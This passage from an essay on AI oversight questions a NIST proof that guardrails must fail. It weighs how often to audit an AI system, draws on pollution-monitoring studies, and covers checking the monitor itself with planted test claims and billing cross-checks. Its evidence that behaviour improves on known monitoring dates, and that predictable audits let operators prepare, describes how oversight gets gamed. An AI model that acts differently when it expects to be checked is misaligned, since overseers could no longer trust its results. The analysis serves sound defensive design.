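In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports moving to "a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model" for AI. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the institute, wrote it. The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

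1. Consider the statement "every program that prints this text is longer than a million bits". It is true of infinitely many texts.
2. Suppose that a fixed proof-checking program could confirm the statement for at least one of them.
3. Another program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first text for which the checker confirms the statement, and print that text.
4. This search program needs about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. If it is shorter than a million bits in total, it has printed a text that no program so short can print.

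This is a contradiction, so for large enough numbers the checker can never confirm such a statement, however many of them are true.

Vassilev applies this result to the prompts that a policy forbids and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the proof in the 2025 paper. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that refuses every prompt would also stop every attack, so a theorem about the limits of filters has to require that they let harmless prompts through.

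Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) include that requirement in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, but for a model's outputs instead of its prompts. They prove that if a model could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on any program that would ever perform a harmful action. No general method can predict what every program will do, so every filter for that policy makes infinitely many mistakes.

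Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted outputs as we like, though there may be no general method for building such filters. Real models also stop after a limited length, so a perfect filter for them exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

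A monitor can be perfect if it sees every action before it happens, can stop it, and has an exact list of forbidden actions. The agency could enforce the rule "never return a claim that no caseworker has opened" this way. But the limit still applies to a monitor that has to judge whether a letter to a claimant is misleading, just as it applies to a filter.

Even if we accept Vassilev's broader conclusion, it doesn't particularly support continuous monitoring. Vassilev counts monitoring, drift detection and audit trails among the guardrails, so the conclusion would apply to them too, and to every updated set of rules. The theorem also doesn't include time, so we can't use it to choose between daily and yearly checks. Vassilev claims only that adding newly discovered attacks to the rules "may be effective".

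NIST recommends having in-house attackers constantly look for new weaknesses, updating the system continuously, and preparing to recover quickly from a successful attack. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible, but its basis is economic, and it could be tested by measuring what an attack costs before and after updates. The mathematics is more useful for challenging a vendor who promises that a system will be secure forever.

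### Cleaner air on monitored days

US air pollution monitoring provides better evidence for frequent checks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, on dates it published before each year began. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent where a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared where the air had recently been good. Sites that measured every day had no gap, and at the other sites the gap disappeared when a monitor shut down. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, since on monitored days they were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings asking residents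 to pollute less.

The satellite gives only an indirect measure, once each morning. But little besides the monitoring schedule follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is a very plausible cause. The average effect is small, and the larger effect appeared where accurate readings mattered most.

Detection also takes longer if the agency or its vendor prepares for a known audit date. If preparation cut the yearly review's chance of finding a failure from 0.8 to 0.4, the average delay would rise from 334 days to 790. The agency could instead mix test claims into ordinary traffic at random times, which costs little more than running them on a known date. The EPA, by contrast, had avoided random dates for air monitoring because of the administrative cost.

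Taking readings daily instead of every six days only about doubled the annual cost of a site, from about $21,000 to $41,000, and cut the cost per reading from roughly $350 to $110. Much of the cost of automated AI tests is likewise in building them, so running them more often should add relatively little.

Some evidence suggests that constant measurement can reduce harm as well as reveal it. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that after China introduced real-time air monitors, officials took more action against local polluters, chose their targets better, and reduced total pollution. This depended on officials having the power to act on the readings and using it.

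### Three speeds of checking

Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how quickly the thing being checked changes. They recommend periodic reviews of governance, automated monitoring of live behaviour, and reviews triggered by events such as a training run, a new release or an incident.

Gomez and colleagues reach a similar design for internal auditors. Auditors commonly examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. But AI companies have recently released major models about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of the current model would examine only about one in three. Gomez and colleagues would keep yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and move to quarterly ones after a serious incident or for the highest risks. For unexpected problems, they suggest a narrow, rapid review that takes six to eight weeks.

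For the benefits agency, a combined schedule might look like this:

| Subject | Check | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| How the model sorts claims | Prepared claims with known answers | Every night, and after any announced change |
| Sudden shifts in real claims | Count of returned claims by type of evidence | Every day |
| Whether caseworkers read claims before approving a return | Logs from randomly chosen weeks | Several times a year, without warning |
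| Appeals, staffing, authority to switch off the model | Documents and interviews | Once a year |
| A serious incident or an unexplained test result | Rapid review | When it happens |

The last row covers unannounced changes. If the vendor alters the model without telling the agency, a poor result in the nightly test can trigger the review instead.

Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit certificate name the model version, safety settings and method of deployment that the auditor examined. The certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

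It is hard to decide which changes are material, and there is no agreed standard yet. If every small update suspended the agency's certificate, claims processing would keep stopping, and managers would soon look for ways around the rule. But a rule that counted only a new model name might miss the March update. One option is to compare how the system sorts the prepared claims before and after an update. The certificate would lapse if clearly more claims changed queue than normally do between two runs of an unchanged system.

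### What frequent checks cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an outside audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level of assurance. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two, which require continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" if auditors keep returning to the same safety and engineering teams.

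The delay formula gives a rough way to weigh these costs against the harm from slow detection. Let c be the cost of one check, f the number of new failures per day that the check can see, and h the harm that each failure does per day until someone finds it. The combined cost of checking and harm is lowest when:

T = √( c ÷ (f × h × (1/r − 1/2)) )

Suppose that two such failures start each year and each does $1,000 of harm a day:

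| Check | Cost of one check | Chance of finding the failure | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | $20 | 0.05 | About half a day |
| Expert test of the system | $20,000 | 0.8 | About 10 weeks |
| Full outside audit | $450,000 | 0.8 | About 11 months |

The first two prices are invented, and the third is the middle of the range for a basic outside audit. Because of the square root, a check that costs a hundredth as much is worth running only ten times as often, if nothing else differs. More harmful failures justify shorter intervals. By this calculation, a yearly audit would be too infrequent at a leading AI company, where one failure could cost far more than $1,000 a day.

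The $20 also leaves out the cost of having staff read the alerts, most of which are false when failures are rare. If including that cost brings each automated run to $500, the best interval rises to about two days.

### Checking the monitor

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, or its operator can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US local governments skipped air measurements when they expected bad results. They compared gaps in the data with the governments' own pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on alert days. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

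Using an outside operator doesn't fully solve the problem. Fisman and colleagues found that Chinese cities gave business to the firms running their monitors. The agency therefore needs evidence about the monitor from a source that the monitor's operator doesn't control, such as billing records. Facchini had no record from 2025 of which models had answered, but for three of the four models, the providers' billing records matched the expected volume of text to within a few per cent. An auditor could compare the number of requests in the agency's logs with the number on the vendor's invoice. A much higher number on the invoice would suggest that some requests were never logged.

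Planted faults test the rest of the chain. Someone outside the monitoring team could submit a claim each week that ought to raise an alert, and then see whether the claims manager hears about it. If the monitor had stopped working, one such test would reveal it nine times out of ten, and the result took a day to report, the average delay would be:

7/2 + 7 × (0.1/0.9) + 1 ≈ 5 days

Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools create a potential "infinite regress", since each tool needs another check. In practice, the second check can be much simpler than the first. A weekly planted claim needs no software beyond a calendar reminder, and if the person responsible forgets it, the yearly auditor can see the gap in the record.
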